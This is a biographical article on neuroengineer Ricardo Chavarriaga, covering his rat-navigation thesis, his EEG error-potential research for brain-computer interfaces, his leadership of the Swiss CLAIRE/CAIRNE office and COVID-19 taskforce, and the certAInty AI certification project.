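# Ricardo Chavarriaga: a career in neuroengineering, responsible AI and technical standards

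## Education in Cali and Lausanne, and the doctoral research

Ricardo Chavarriaga is a Colombian-trained engineer who works in Switzerland on responsible AI, the practices for making AI systems reliable, lawful and acceptable to the people they affect. He leads the Responsible AI Innovation group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW). According to ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation Group* page, the group's fields include the ethically aligned design of autonomous systems and the governance of AI and neurotechnology, which is any technology that measures or changes nervous system activity. He also heads the Swiss office of CLAIRE, a European confederation of AI laboratories now abbreviated CAIRNE.

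He trained as an electronics engineer in Cali and earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He then researched brain-computer interfaces for almost fourteen years, first at the Idiap research institute and then back at EPFL. He moved to ZHAW in January 2020. Since 2017 he has chaired a group on neurotechnology standards at the IEEE, the international engineering association.

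Three technical ideas recur in Chavarriaga's career. The first, electroencephalography (EEG), is the recording of the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of many neurons through the skull, so the signal is weak and blurred. EEG shows precisely when brain activity occurred, but only roughly where.

A brain-computer interface turns measured brain activity into commands or feedback for a device. A typical EEG system records a short stretch of signal, filters out noise and extracts a few features, such as the strength of a rhythm over the brain area that controls movement. A classifier, a program fitted to earlier recordings, then matches those features to an intention. For example, a user might steer a wheelchair left by imagining moving the left hand. Many publications, including some of Chavarriaga's, use the term "brain-machine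 interface" instead.

Chavarriaga's doctoral research used reinforcement learning heavily. In reinforcement learning, a learner works out which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, without being told the right answer. It tries an action, observes the reward and the new situation, and adjusts its estimate of how good the action was. This is difficult when rewards are delayed. If a rat turns left and finds food ten turns later, the learning method has to determine how much credit the left turn deserves. Chavarriaga now teaches a bachelor's module on reinforcement learning. He began working with EEG only after his doctoral research.

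### Training, 1991–2005

Two records cover his training: the CV at the back of his doctoral thesis and his ZHAW staff profile, *Dr. Ricardo Chavarriaga*. He published the thesis, *Spatial learning and navigation in the rat* (2005), under his full surname, Chavarriaga Lozano.

Chavarriaga studied at the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Cali from July 1991 to March 1998. As an undergraduate research assistant there in 1996 and 1997, he designed digital hardware to control a robotic arm with six degrees of freedom and wrote parallel software for simulating neural networks. In 1998 he held a similar post at the Universidad de Murcia in Cartagena, Spain, where he developed a controller that used neural networks and visual feedback to move a robotic arm. He then returned to the Javeriana as a lecturer in 1999 and 2000, teaching linear circuits, instrumentation and machine learning.

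Chavarriaga then attended EPFL's graduate school in computer science from September 2000 to July 2001 and did his doctorate from August 2001 to December 2005. Wulfram Gerstner supervised him. In Gerstner's Laboratory of Computational Neuroscience, Chavarriaga also supervised student projects and assisted in courses on programming and machine learning. His thesis acknowledgements thank Gerstner for introducing him to "a subject entirely new to me: the neurobiology of animal behaviour", and also thank José del R. Millán, later his co-author on many EEG papers.

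The thesis CV and the ZHAW profile differ slightly. The CV lists the Cali degree as electrical engineering, while the profile lists it as electronics engineering, which matches the thesis's title page. The CV lists the graduate school only under 2001. The ZHAW profile omits both assistantships and the lectureship, and with them his work on robots and neural networks before he came to Switzerland. The thesis, EPFL no. 3421, is officially dated 2005 and was printed in 2006.

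### Two ways to find a goal

A rat that can see its goal, or a marker above it, can head straight for it, which Chavarriaga calls a cue response. When nothing visible marks the goal, the rat makes a place response, which requires it to sense where it is and where the goal lies. The two responses seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the hippocampus fail to find hidden goals, while damage to the dorsal striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, impairs learning to approach visible ones. The hippocampus also contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in one particular spot, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971.

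Chavarriaga Lozano wanted to know how an animal could build a map of its surroundings from its senses and choose between the two kinds of response. He extended models that Angelo Arleo and Thomas Strösslin had built in the same laboratory. His version is a neural network that steers a simulated robot, the "agent", around a small arena.

The agent starts building its map from vision. At each new spot it measures the distance to the nearest wall in 21 directions, and a new "view cell" stores those distances and the agent's heading. The cell then fires most strongly when the agent has a similar view while facing a similar way. View cells feed a second layer, where connections strengthen between cells that are active together. Several views from one spot can therefore come to activate a single cell, which responds to that spot whichever way the agent faces.

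The other input is self-motion. The agent estimates its position by adding up the length and direction of its steps. Errors accumulate, so at every step the model moves this estimate a tenth of the way toward the position that vision indicates. In a test walk with added noise, the corrected estimate stayed within 38 mm of the true position, with a mean error of 12 mm, while the uncorrected one drifted. Vision and self-motion together drive the simulated place cells.

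These place cells feed 36 action cells, one for every ten degrees of the compass. Each action cell's activity represents the reward the agent can expect from moving in that direction, and the 36 activities combine into one proposed heading. A second set of action cells works the same way but takes its input from a strip of greyscale image, in which a visible goal appears as a dark patch against white walls.

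### The learning rule

Both sets of action cells learn by temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that compares successive predictions of reward. In the thesis's notation the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γQ(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Q(s, a) is the future reward expected from taking action a in state s, and r is the reward just received. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The estimate then changes by ΔQ = ηδₜ, where η is the learning rate.

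Here is one update, with numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose the agent valued its last move at 0.5. The move brought no reward, but it led to a spot where the best next action, which the agent takes, has a value of 0.8. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

- δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22
- ΔQ = 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022
- new value = 0.5 + 0.022 = 0.522

The move has gained value without bringing any reward, because it led to a promising place. Over many trials, value spreads backwards in this way from the goal to the places that lead to it. The thesis used more cautious settings, a discount rate of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, which would raise the value by only 0.0014 under this basic rule.

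The full model stores these values in the connections between cells, and two further factors scale each change. One is an eligibility trace, a fading record of which connections were recently active, so that a reward also strengthens the moves that came shortly before it. The other allows larger changes in whichever strategy has been predicting reward well, so a strategy that doesn't help in the current task mostly keeps what it learned earlier.

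### How the strategies compete

The two sets of action cells may produce different headings, and the agent can follow only one. Each strategy has a gating value, a learned weight that rises when the strategy's predictions are comparatively accurate. The probability of following a strategy is its gating value multiplied by its predicted reward, divided by the sum of the two strategies' products.

A strategy's expected reward can therefore outweigh its track record. In *A Computational Model of Parallel Navigation Systems in Rodents*, Chavarriaga, Strösslin and colleagues (2005) describe a stage at which the place strategy had an average gating value of 0.45. Near the former goal location, the agent still chose the place strategy more than 80% of the time. If the other strategy's gating value was 0.55, the place strategy's predicted reward there must have been about five times as high.

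The agent keeps using one strategy until the accumulated prediction error passes a threshold, and only then do the two strategies compete again. If it chose anew at every step, it would keep wavering between them.

### Tests against rat experiments

Some of the tests concerned only the map. In an open arena, real place cells mostly fire whichever way the rat is facing, but on a narrow track many fire in only one direction of travel. Markus and colleagues measured this in 1995 with an index that runs from 0, for no preference, to 1, for a cell that is silent in the opposite direction. Chavarriaga Lozano's simulated cells averaged 0.35 after random wandering and 0.70 after a fixed route. An agent that always passes a spot in the same direction sees only one view from it, so the cell stays tied to that view. Earlier models from the laboratory had not explained this behaviour. In mazes, however,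 the simulated cells were less directional than the rats' cells.

He also repeated, in simulation, a 1996 experiment by Gothard, Skaggs and McNaughton, in which rats ran back and forth between a fixed reward site and a box that the experimenters moved while the rat was running away from it. Early in a run the rats' place cells fired at set distances from the starting point, and later at set distances from the destination. The simulated cells did the same. In the model, the shift from one reference point to the other built up evenly along the track, whereas the cells in Gothard's rats kept firing relative to the starting point for longer. A later study by Redish and colleagues also found an even shift.

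The main tests of navigation used the water maze, a pool of coloured water in which a rat must find an escape platform. Devan and White trained rats in 1999 with the platform always in one place, visible on six days and just under the surface on three. On the tenth day they put a visible platform somewhere new. Some intact rats swam straight to it, while others went to the old location before turning toward the visible platform. Chavarriaga described this second group as "nearly half" of the intact rats in his thesis, but he and his colleagues put it at 60% in the journal article, although both texts describe the same experiment. The discrepancy matters little because the comparison with the model did not depend on the exact share.

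The simulated agent learned both versions of the task and produced both kinds of path on the test day, including the change of course halfway. When Chavarriaga switched off the place strategy, the agent reached the visible platform faster. This parallels the finding that rats with hippocampal damage outperform intact rats on this test, but it's weak evidence for the model because the place strategy was directing the agent to the wrong spot, so removing it was almost certain to help.

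A 1998 experiment by Pearce, Roberts and Good provided a harder test of the model. The platform stood at a fixed distance and direction from a single landmark, and the experimenters moved both after every four trials. Intact rats did badly on the first trial after a move and then improved quickly. Rats with hippocampal damage did better on the first trial but hardly improved. The full model behaved like the intact rats, and the model with only the cue strategy behaved like the damaged ones. Chavarriaga and colleagues used one set of parameters for all the navigation simulations, which makes it less likely that they had tuned the model to each result. The agreement is still qualitative, based on similar curves averaged over ten simulated runs.

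They also made testable predictions. One was that a rat starting the final trial near the old platform site would be more likely to go there first. Devan and White had used starting points equally far from both sites, so their data could not test this. Another was that release of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, would not rise in the striatum during the hidden-platform trials.

### Limitations

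The model's clearest failure is that it doesn't reproduce the way habit takes over with long training. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats to run to one arm of a T-shaped maze, then turned the maze around. After eight days of training, most rats still went to the same place in the room. After sixteen, most made the same body turn as before and ended up in the wrong arm. When both strategies work equally well, the model gives them equal chances, however long the training lasts. In *Competition between cue response and place response* (2005), Chavarriaga, Strösslin and colleagues proposed that the dorsolateral striatum has direct connections to the brain's motor areas and the hippocampus does not, so a well-practised cue response starts before the place response. They left adding this mechanism for a later version of the model.

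Chavarriaga Lozano lists other gaps in the model. The calculation that decides between strategies is not meant to be biologically realistic, so the model cannot be used to test which brain structure makes the choice. Its cells have firing rates but no individual spikes, so it cannot capture anything that depends on precise timing. It leaves out two parts of the hippocampal system, the dentate gyrus and area CA3. Its sensory input is also crude, consisting of distances to walls and a strip of grey. Colleagues had already run the place strategy on a real robot with camera images, but the competition between strategies had run only in simulation.

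By the end of his doctorate, he had seven publications in print or in press, four of them journal articles. He joined Idiap in January 2006, the month after finishing it.

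## The brain-computer interface research at Idiap and EPFL, 2006–2019

Chavarriaga worked with the same group leader, José del R. Millán, at both Idiap and EPFL. He was a research scientist at Idiap in Martigny from January 2006 to December 2008, while Millán was a senior researcher there. Millán moved to EPFL in 2009 to help establish its Center for Neuroprosthetics, according to EPFL's page about him. Chavarriaga started at EPFL in January of that year and was a research scientist and lecturer there until August 2019.

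Millán's page lists about forty papers that he and Chavarriaga wrote together up to 2015. Many list a doctoral student first, Chavarriaga in the middle and Millán last. The first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the group, so Chavarriaga's middle position often doesn't show what he contributed. His contribution is clearest in the research on error-related potentials, where he was first author of two early papers and a long review.

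### What evokes an error potential

An error-related potential, or error potential, is a brief EEG pattern that appears when a person notices an error. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four situations that evoke one. People may realise at once that they have made a mistake, learn from feedback that an earlier choice was wrong, watch another person or a machine make a mistake, or use a brain-computer interface that does something they didn't intend.

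After a mistaken key press, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within about 50 to 100 milliseconds, but when a brain-computer interface misreads a command, the response comes later. The difference between wrong and right trials then has a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one at 250 and another large positive one at 320. These figures come from *Errare machinale est*, a review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) of the first decade or so of research on using the signal. Estimates of the signal's source point to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

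Many neuroscientists link error potentials to prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual outcomes that also drove learning in Chavarriaga's thesis model.

The rarity of errors contributes to the signal but does not fully explain it. Machines in these experiments usually err in only about a fifth of trials, so the potentials could reflect surprise at a rare event. Millán's group tested this by raising the error rate to 40% in one experiment and 50% in another, and the potentials shrank but kept their shape.

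### Detecting one error at a time

A working interface has to detect the pattern in a single trial, without the averaging over hundreds of trials that makes it easy to see. Researchers usually start with a calibration session in which a person watches a device make planned errors, so they know which stretches of EEG followed an error. They remove frequencies above 10 or 20 Hz, keep the signal from a few electrodes between roughly 200 and 600 milliseconds after each action, and fit a classifier to these examples. A common choice is linear discriminant analysis, which computes a weighted sum of the measurements and compares it with a threshold.

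In the studies that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed, accuracy was often between 70% and 80%. Detectors tended to recognise correct actions better than errors, partly because calibration produces fewer examples of errors.

### Cancelling wrong commands

The simplest use of a detected error is to cancel the command that caused it. Suppose an interface reads the user's intention correctly 80% of the time, and a detector flags 75% of the errors but also 20% of the correct commands. Out of 100 commands:

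- 80 are correct. The detector flags 16 of them, and 64 stand.
- 20 are wrong. The detector flags 15 of them, and 5 stand.

Of the 69 commands that remain, 64 (about 93%) are correct. But 31 commands are discarded, and more than half of those were correct.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the effect of a wrong command. If the commands move a cursor one step at a time, each wrong step takes another step to undo. Without the detector the user advances 80 − 20 = 60 steps, and with it 64 − 5 = 59, so there is no gain. If the interface had been right only 70% of the time, the same detector would have raised progress from 40 steps to 48.5. Correction therefore helps most when the interface is inaccurate. Two studies of brain-controlled spelling systems in the 2014 review fit this pattern, though a third found larger gains among the more accurate spellers.

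Pierre Ferrez and Millán had tested cancellation in real time in 2008 with two people who moved a cursor by imagining movements. Errors fell from about 30% to under 9%. In a later spelling experiment by another group, however, some participants preferred the system without correction because they noticed no benefit, even though their error potentials were easy to detect.

### Error potentials as rewards

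Chavarriaga's main contribution concerned also using error potentials to train devices that can act by themselves. In most brain-computer interfaces the user has to produce every command, but with these devices the user only has to watch, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm can treat each error potential as a punishment.

The device can learn even from a fairly inaccurate detector. Suppose it receives −1 when the detector in the example above flags an action and +1 when it doesn't. On average, the device then receives 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for a correct action and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for a wrong one. Individual rewards are often misleading, but over repeated tries the device can tell good actions from bad ones. It couldn't learn from a detector that flagged both equally often.

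In *To Err Is Human* (2007), Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, working at Idiap, recorded EEG while people watched a system they could not control. Single trials were enough to distinguish errors from correct actions, and the resulting signal allowed fast learning of the strategy the person had in mind.

Chavarriaga and Millán developed the work in a 2010 journal paper, *Learning from EEG error-related potentials in noninvasive brain-computer interfaces*. Six healthy participants watched a cursor move in steps along a line and judged whether each step went toward the target. In an analysis done after the recordings, a learning algorithm found the best way to move the cursor despite the detector's mistakes. The detector worked as well several months later as just after calibration. But no device had yet learned while the participants watched, so the analysis could not show whether detection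 would remain reliable as a device improved and its errors became rarer.

### Teaching a robot arm

A group in Zaragoza made the first live test in 2010, with two people and a simulated robot, then worked with Millán's laboratory on a larger one. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), twelve able-bodied volunteers taught three devices on separate days: a cursor with nine positions on a line, a simulated robot arm that moved between thirteen positions in four directions, and a real arm with the same layout. The real arm stood two metres from the participant and pointed at positions on a transparent panel between them.

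Calibration took about 25 minutes on average. Each participant watched about 350 movements, a fifth of which were wrong. The researchers obtained 312 measurements per movement from eight electrodes and kept the most informative ones, 36 on average, for a linear discriminant classifier.

In the test itself, only the participant knew where the target was. The device began by moving at random and received −1 or +1 after every movement. It learned by Q-learning, a close relative of the rule in Chavarriaga's thesis:

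new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the position the device has just reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. All values started at zero and the learning rate α was 0.1, so the value of a first movement rose to 0.1 if it was judged correct and fell to −0.1 if it was judged wrong. The discount rate γ was only 0.4. A learner that gets feedback after every step does not need to give much weight to later rewards, unlike the thesis's simulated rat, which was rewarded only at the goal.

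Each run lasted 100 movements, and the device returned to a new starting position whenever it reached the target. These are the averages for the targets used in calibration:

| Device | Detection accuracy | Targets reached per run | Targets reached by random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 73.8% | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Simulated arm | 72.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Real arm | 74.3% | 12.8 | 2.3 |

By the end of a run, the cursor needed about 1.2 times the minimum number of movements to reach the target, and the arms needed about twice the minimum. Detection accuracy stayed stable as errors became rarer, which answered the question left open in 2010. Results varied widely between people, and one participant's detector did no better than chance with the simulated arm.

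Iturrate and colleagues had strong evidence that the classifiers weren't picking up where participants were looking, which was a possibility because eye movements also produce electrical signals. They calibrated the arm detectors with targets at the top and bottom only, then tested them on targets at the left and right. Participants reached about as many of the new targets as of the old ones. When the researchers used the same classifiers to tell one direction of movement from another, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

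The tasks were small, however. With thirteen positions and at most four actions in each, the arm had no more than 52 values to learn, and it started from zero for every new target. The researchers left open whether the method would work for more complex tasks.

Iñaki Iturrate was the first of the 2015 paper's five authors, and Chavarriaga was the second. The cursor task came from Chavarriaga's 2010 paper with Millán, and the 2015 paper presents the arm experiments as an extension of that work.

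### Adapting a robot to its user

The robot arms in the 2015 work moved in steps that were either right or wrong. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, studied continuous movement and personal preferences for how close a robot arm should pass to an obstacle. Eight able-bodied participants used a joystick to send the arm left or right past a wine glass. The arm determined its own path, and participants released the joystick if a collision seemed likely. Another five moved objects between four places on a table with obstacles in the way.

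The researchers used the joystick releases, which marked when participants expected an error, to calibrate the detector over about 400 movements. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards behind examples of behaviour. Each path of the arm served as an example, weighted by the probability that it had not evoked an error potential. The algorithm used these examples to set two parameters, the arm's safety margin and how strongly it swerved.

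Three examples were enough to start with. In the wine-glass task, participants corrected 60 of 224 movements (27%) before the robot adapted and 9 of 336 (3%) afterwards. In the table task, the rate fell from 21% to 7.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the earlier movements used random settings and almost any sensible setting would have reduced corrections. Participants with more accurate detectors made fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.66), which is better evidence that the brain signal mattered, although thirteen people is a small sample.

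Releasing a joystick involves its own brain activity, so Batzianoulis and colleagues ran a control experiment in which participants also watched the arm while an experimenter held the joystick. Six people provided usable data. When the experimenter held the joystick, their responses to risky paths closely resembled those of participants who held it themselves.

Chavarriaga seems to have played a supporting role in the paper. He was fifth of seven authors, and it was published more than two years after he left EPFL. The *Publications* list of the CNBI Lab, Millán's present laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, marks four of the other authors with asterisks, which usually means that they contributed equally. Chavarriaga's involvement does date from his EPFL years, since he co-authored a 2019 conference paper on the same problem.

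### Driving and body-worn sensors

Chavarriaga had a more prominent part in a project with the carmaker Nissan. He was first author of its 2018 overview, *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience*. In it, he, Ušćumlić and colleagues proposed that brain signals could add to what a car's own sensors detect. Four of the eight authors also held posts at Nissan.

In *Action prediction based on anticipatory brain potentials during simulated driving* (2015), Khaliliardali, Chavarriaga and colleagues studied slow changes in EEG that build up as a person prepares for an expected event. They aimed to let a car infer what the driver was about to do. Millán's group also used error potentials to estimate whether drivers agreed with a driving assistant's advice. Offline accuracy was about 70% in a simulator and 68% in a real car, and live tests gave similar results.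 These accuracies are above chance but too low for a car to act safely on the signal alone.

Chavarriaga also worked on recognising people's activities from sensors worn on the body. EPFL lists him as first author of *The Opportunity Challenge* (2013), which introduced a benchmark database so that teams could compare their methods on the same recordings. In another 2013 paper, again as first author, he dealt with sensors that slip or rotate, which changes the signal even when the wearer's activity stays the same. This research overlapped with his EEG work in 2010, when he and several of the same colleagues used error potentials to update a system that recognised gestures from acceleration sensors, though only in offline tests.

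### The limits of the method, and later work

*Errare machinale est* describes how far error potentials were from everyday use in 2014. Most experiments used separate steps, typically two seconds or more apart, so that the detector could check for a response at a known time. But a wheelchair or an artificial arm moves continuously, and its user may notice a mistake at any moment.

Researchers have made the most progress on this problem. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, studied the signal in ten people who steered a cursor continuously in a video game. In the 2021 robot-arm experiments, researchers detected it live during continuous movement, but accuracy fell from 83% when they specified which part of the movement to check to 70% when the detector had to scan the whole movement.

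Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) took this research further in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, on which Chavarriaga was third of four authors. Sixteen participants moved a cursor toward targets over three sessions, and the researchers occasionally rotated its path by varying angles. Their detector monitored the EEG continuously and worked across sessions. Its output also varied with the size of the error, and the researchers could use this relationship to predict how large an error had to be for each person to notice it. A device might therefore be able to estimate the size of its errors as well as detect them. Millán's laboratory has continued this research without Chavarriaga. *Brain-Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (2026), a study with 32 participants, also found that a late part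 of the response grew with the size of the error.

There is less evidence of progress with disabled users, who are the most likely to need such devices. The 2014 review described one study of six people with severe motor impairments, five of whom had the degenerative disease ALS. Correction improved their use of a spelling system, but only about half as much as for healthy people of the same age. All the participants in the 2015 and 2021 robot experiments were able-bodied.

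The review also called for larger trials under realistic conditions. Other laboratories have since confirmed the basic method. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used error potentials as rewards for a robot that learned to respond to gestures. They detected the potentials with 91% balanced accuracy in a simulation with seven people. But *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026), a review of thirteen studies, found that all had taken place in laboratories.

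Part of the difficulty is that conventional EEG electrodes need conductive gel. Chavarriaga co-authored a 2025 evaluation of dry electrodes outside the laboratory, based on a large set of recordings. The evaluation is relevant to the practicality of EEG, but it covered motor imagery, in which users imagine movements, and did not test error detection. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports clear differences between error and correct trials in recordings from both dry and conventional electrodes.

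Another complaint in the 2014 review was that research groups measured performance differently, which made their results hard to compare. Chavarriaga returned to this problem as second author of the NERVE-ML checklist (2025), which covers the reproducibility and validity of machine learning in neural engineering. He has also worked on deliberate attacks against brain-computer interfaces, a danger the review did not discuss. Two papers from 2020 and 2023, which ZHAW lists among his publications, showed that tiny changes to an EEG signal can make a brain-controlled speller choose the wrong letters, and that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an EEG-based interface.

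## The move to ZHAW and the Swiss office of CLAIRE

Chavarriaga left EPFL in August 2019 and joined ZHAW in January 2020. He was still interested in brain-computer interfaces but had also become interested in how new technologies reach the people who could use them. In *The brain as a code machine* (2020), a profile in ZHAW's magazine, he said he had wanted to concentrate on "efficient and responsible technology transfer". Technology transfer means turning research results into products and services.

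ZHAW suited him because it focused on applied research and had more experience of working with companies. The move also took him to German-speaking Switzerland, where he wanted to get to know the institutions after working in the French-speaking part for almost two decades. He kept doing research because he thought it helped him understand the difficulties of developing a technology.

His training in 2019 supports this account, although a university magazine is likely to present a new colleague's move in a good light. According to his ZHAW profile, he gained a professional certificate in project management that June and completed an EPFL course on managing biotech, medtech and pharmaceutical ventures in December. He had therefore begun preparing for work outside the laboratory before he started at ZHAW.

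### Posts at ZHAW

He began as a researcher at the Institute of Applied Information Technology, part of the School of Engineering in Winterthur, and was still there when ZHAW announced the public launch of the CLAIRE office in May 2021. By September he had moved to the school's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. *How much do Swiss politicians know about Artificial Intelligence?* (Sackenreuther, 2021) described him as a researcher there.

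Since September 2023 he has led the centre's Responsible AI Innovation group. He was already familiar with the subject, since several of the group's projects, according to ZHAW, began in another group, MPC, before his was created. In 2023 and 2024 he also co-led the responsible AI theme of Databooster, a programme backed by the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse.

Chavarriaga leads one of the group's recent projects, which began in January 2026 and uses pressure sensors to fit ankle and foot braces for children. Another, the Trustworthy AI Circle, began in May 2026 and aims to help organisations turn general principles into concrete decisions.

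### CLAIRE and its Swiss office

CLAIRE, an international non-profit association, launched in June 2018, two months after the European Commission published a preliminary AI strategy. Its founders wanted Europe to have a name in AI as well known as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In its early outline, CLAIRE planned a network of laboratories that would choose research questions together, and some of the laboratories would serve as centres of excellence. The association has its headquarters in The Hague and offices in several other countries.

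In 2019, ZHAW took the lead in setting up a Swiss office of CLAIRE. The office opened in January 2020, the month Chavarriaga arrived at ZHAW, and he has headed it from the start. It is in Zurich, and ZHAW hosts and supports it through its digital initiative, ZHAW digital. Some of his papers from this period list the office alongside the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where he held a separate fellowship from April 2019 to April 2023.

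The office mainly connects Swiss researchers, companies, public bodies and international organisations with one another and with partners elsewhere in Europe. It also holds public events, which in 2021 included a session on AI in agriculture and a panel on neurotechnology and social justice. CLAIRE's *Office Zurich* page from around the end of that year lists 19 Swiss research members, including laboratories at EPFL, ETH Zurich and Idiap. Six of the 19 were at ZHAW, the office's host university.

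The office launched publicly on 26 May 2021, sixteen months after it opened. The launch was an online event, the first in a series for new offices in Zurich, Oslo, Paris and Brussels. ZHAW's *AI made in Europe* announced speakers from CERN, Microsoft, UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, EPFL and the Swiss government's secretariat for education and research.

Each new office had its own theme. Zurich's was "AI for Good", the use of AI for social benefit, and the office was to work with non-governmental organisations that shared this goal. However, the same announcement describes the office's primary task as expanding the network among companies. This second aim is compatible with the first, and closer to the reasons Chavarriaga gave for joining ZHAW.

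### From CLAIRE to CAIRNE

The association later changed its acronym from CLAIRE to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", but kept its full legal name, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. According to a statement on its website, CLAIRE was already a trademark, and the association's lawyers advised a change when it faced a legal challenge after five years of undisputed use. L3S, a German research centre in the network, dates the change to 1 October 2024.

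Chavarriaga's post did not change. His ZHAW profile still gives his title as "Head, CLAIRE Office Zürich", but lists him under memberships as head of CAIRNE's Zurich office.

### The COVID-19 taskforce

The Swiss office was less than three months old when CLAIRE launched a volunteer effort against COVID-19 on 20 March 2020. Chavarriaga coordinated the taskforce that ran it, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series*. He was also second of fourteen authors on *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi et al., 2021), which describes how the taskforce recruited 150 AI researchers by the end of March.

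The taskforce asked volunteers which of eleven topics they would work on. Seven attracted enough people and a leader, and each became a group with its own coordinator. The taskforce also compiled a catalogue of 129 resources, including 30 datasets and 21 open funding calls, so that volunteers would not duplicate work being done elsewhere.

| Topic group | Volunteers | Work described in the 2021 paper |
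|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 47 | Draft review of AI diagnosis from CT scans and X-rays; plans to compare existing models on the same data |
| Mobility and symptom data | 36 | Early work on forecasting from symptoms that people reported themselves |
| Scheduling and resources | 30 | Collaboration with a hospital in Genoa on staff rotas and operating rooms |
| Bioinformatics | 25 | Public collection of data for finding existing drugs that might work against COVID-19 |
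| Epidemiology | 10 | Models for comparing ways to prevent infection |
| Social media | 8 | Monitoring of unreliable information |
| Robotics | 5 | Catalogue of robots that laboratories could offer and that others needed |

The group sizes add up to more than 150 because volunteers could join several groups. They are also approximate. Bontempi and colleagues report 25 bioinformatics volunteers in one passage and 35 in another.

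The bioinformatics group produced the clearest result. Within two months, it released a network that combined data on human proteins, their interactions with the virus, genes and drugs. Researchers could search this network for drugs that act on relevant proteins.

Some of the other results relied heavily on existing work. AIhub's *The CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative* (2020) credits the groups with the Infodemic Observatory, a tool that tracks misinformation on social media. But the 2021 paper makes clear that the coordinator of the social media group had developed the tool in his own laboratory. The imaging group's need for computing power did lead to a new partnership, which gave CLAIRE members access to high-performance computers in Italy.

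Bontempi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors and public authorities were too busy with the pandemic to advise volunteers, so the groups often had to decide for themselves which problems mattered. Groups whose topics were close to what their members already knew produced results fastest.

Institutions recorded COVID-19 cases in different ways and often could not share medical data openly, which made it hard to assemble the large datasets that machine learning needs. Many hospitals also lacked the software and computers to run advanced AI. The volunteers had to organise groups of up to 47 people remotely. Many didn't know the collaboration tools that software companies use, so groups relied on simple ones and on existing colleagues.

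The paper ends with seven recommendations. The most practical are to include expert volunteers in plans for future crises, settle ethical and data questions at the start, and build links between hospitals and AI researchers before an emergency. The case for another, creating a very large European AI centre, is weaker because shared European infrastructure was among CLAIRE's aims and the taskforce had no such centre to compare itself with.

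The taskforce showed that a new network could recruit experts quickly. There is much less evidence that it helped patients or governments. Bontempi and colleagues wrote when most of the projects were unfinished, and did not measure the effect of the finished ones.

### certAInty: testing whether an AI system can be trusted

From November 2022 to December 2024, Chavarriaga led certAInty, a project to develop a scheme for an outside body to check and certify AI systems. ZHAW developed the scheme with CertX, a certification company in Fribourg. ZHAW's *certAInty* project record lists a budget of CHF 753,657, and Innosuisse paid part of the cost.

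The project responded to a gap between law and engineering. The EU's AI Act, which began to take effect in stages in August 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but developers still have to work out which tests would demonstrate that. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe the resulting scheme in *AI Assessment in Practice* (2025). The team derived a set of objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are processes to follow, documents to write or technical tests to run. The paper's version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance.

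One objective requires the applicant to define how to measure the system's performance and reliability. The applicant must choose and justify suitable measures for each task, and state the performance expected on training, validation and test data.

In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024) had already applied this objective to a model that finds vehicles in photographs of construction sites. They used almost 13,000 images and seven types of vehicle. Their measures included precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the vehicles present that the model finds. If the model reports 100 excavators and 94 are excavators, its precision is 94%.

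For their criterion, they required precision above 90%, averaged over the seven types. They trained the model until it passed that level on the validation images, which developers use to check progress. Then they measured it on separate test images:

| Vehicle | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 85% | 62% |
| Loader | 95% | 85% |
| Excavator | 94% | 85% |
| Roller | 85% | 95% |
| Mobile crane | 75% | 59% |
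| Bulldozer | 89% | 97% |
| Grader | 87% | 96% |

The average precision is (85 + 95 + 94 + 85 + 75 + 89 + 87) / 7, or about 87%, so the model misses the target.

Billeter and colleagues did not state this verdict, and an applicant could miss the target and still meet the objective. The objective is about defining and justifying the measures, so even a model that performs badly could satisfy it, and a certifier would have to check the performance as well. Billeter and colleagues chose the 90% target arbitrarily to demonstrate the procedure, but a real applicant would have to explain why that level was safe enough.

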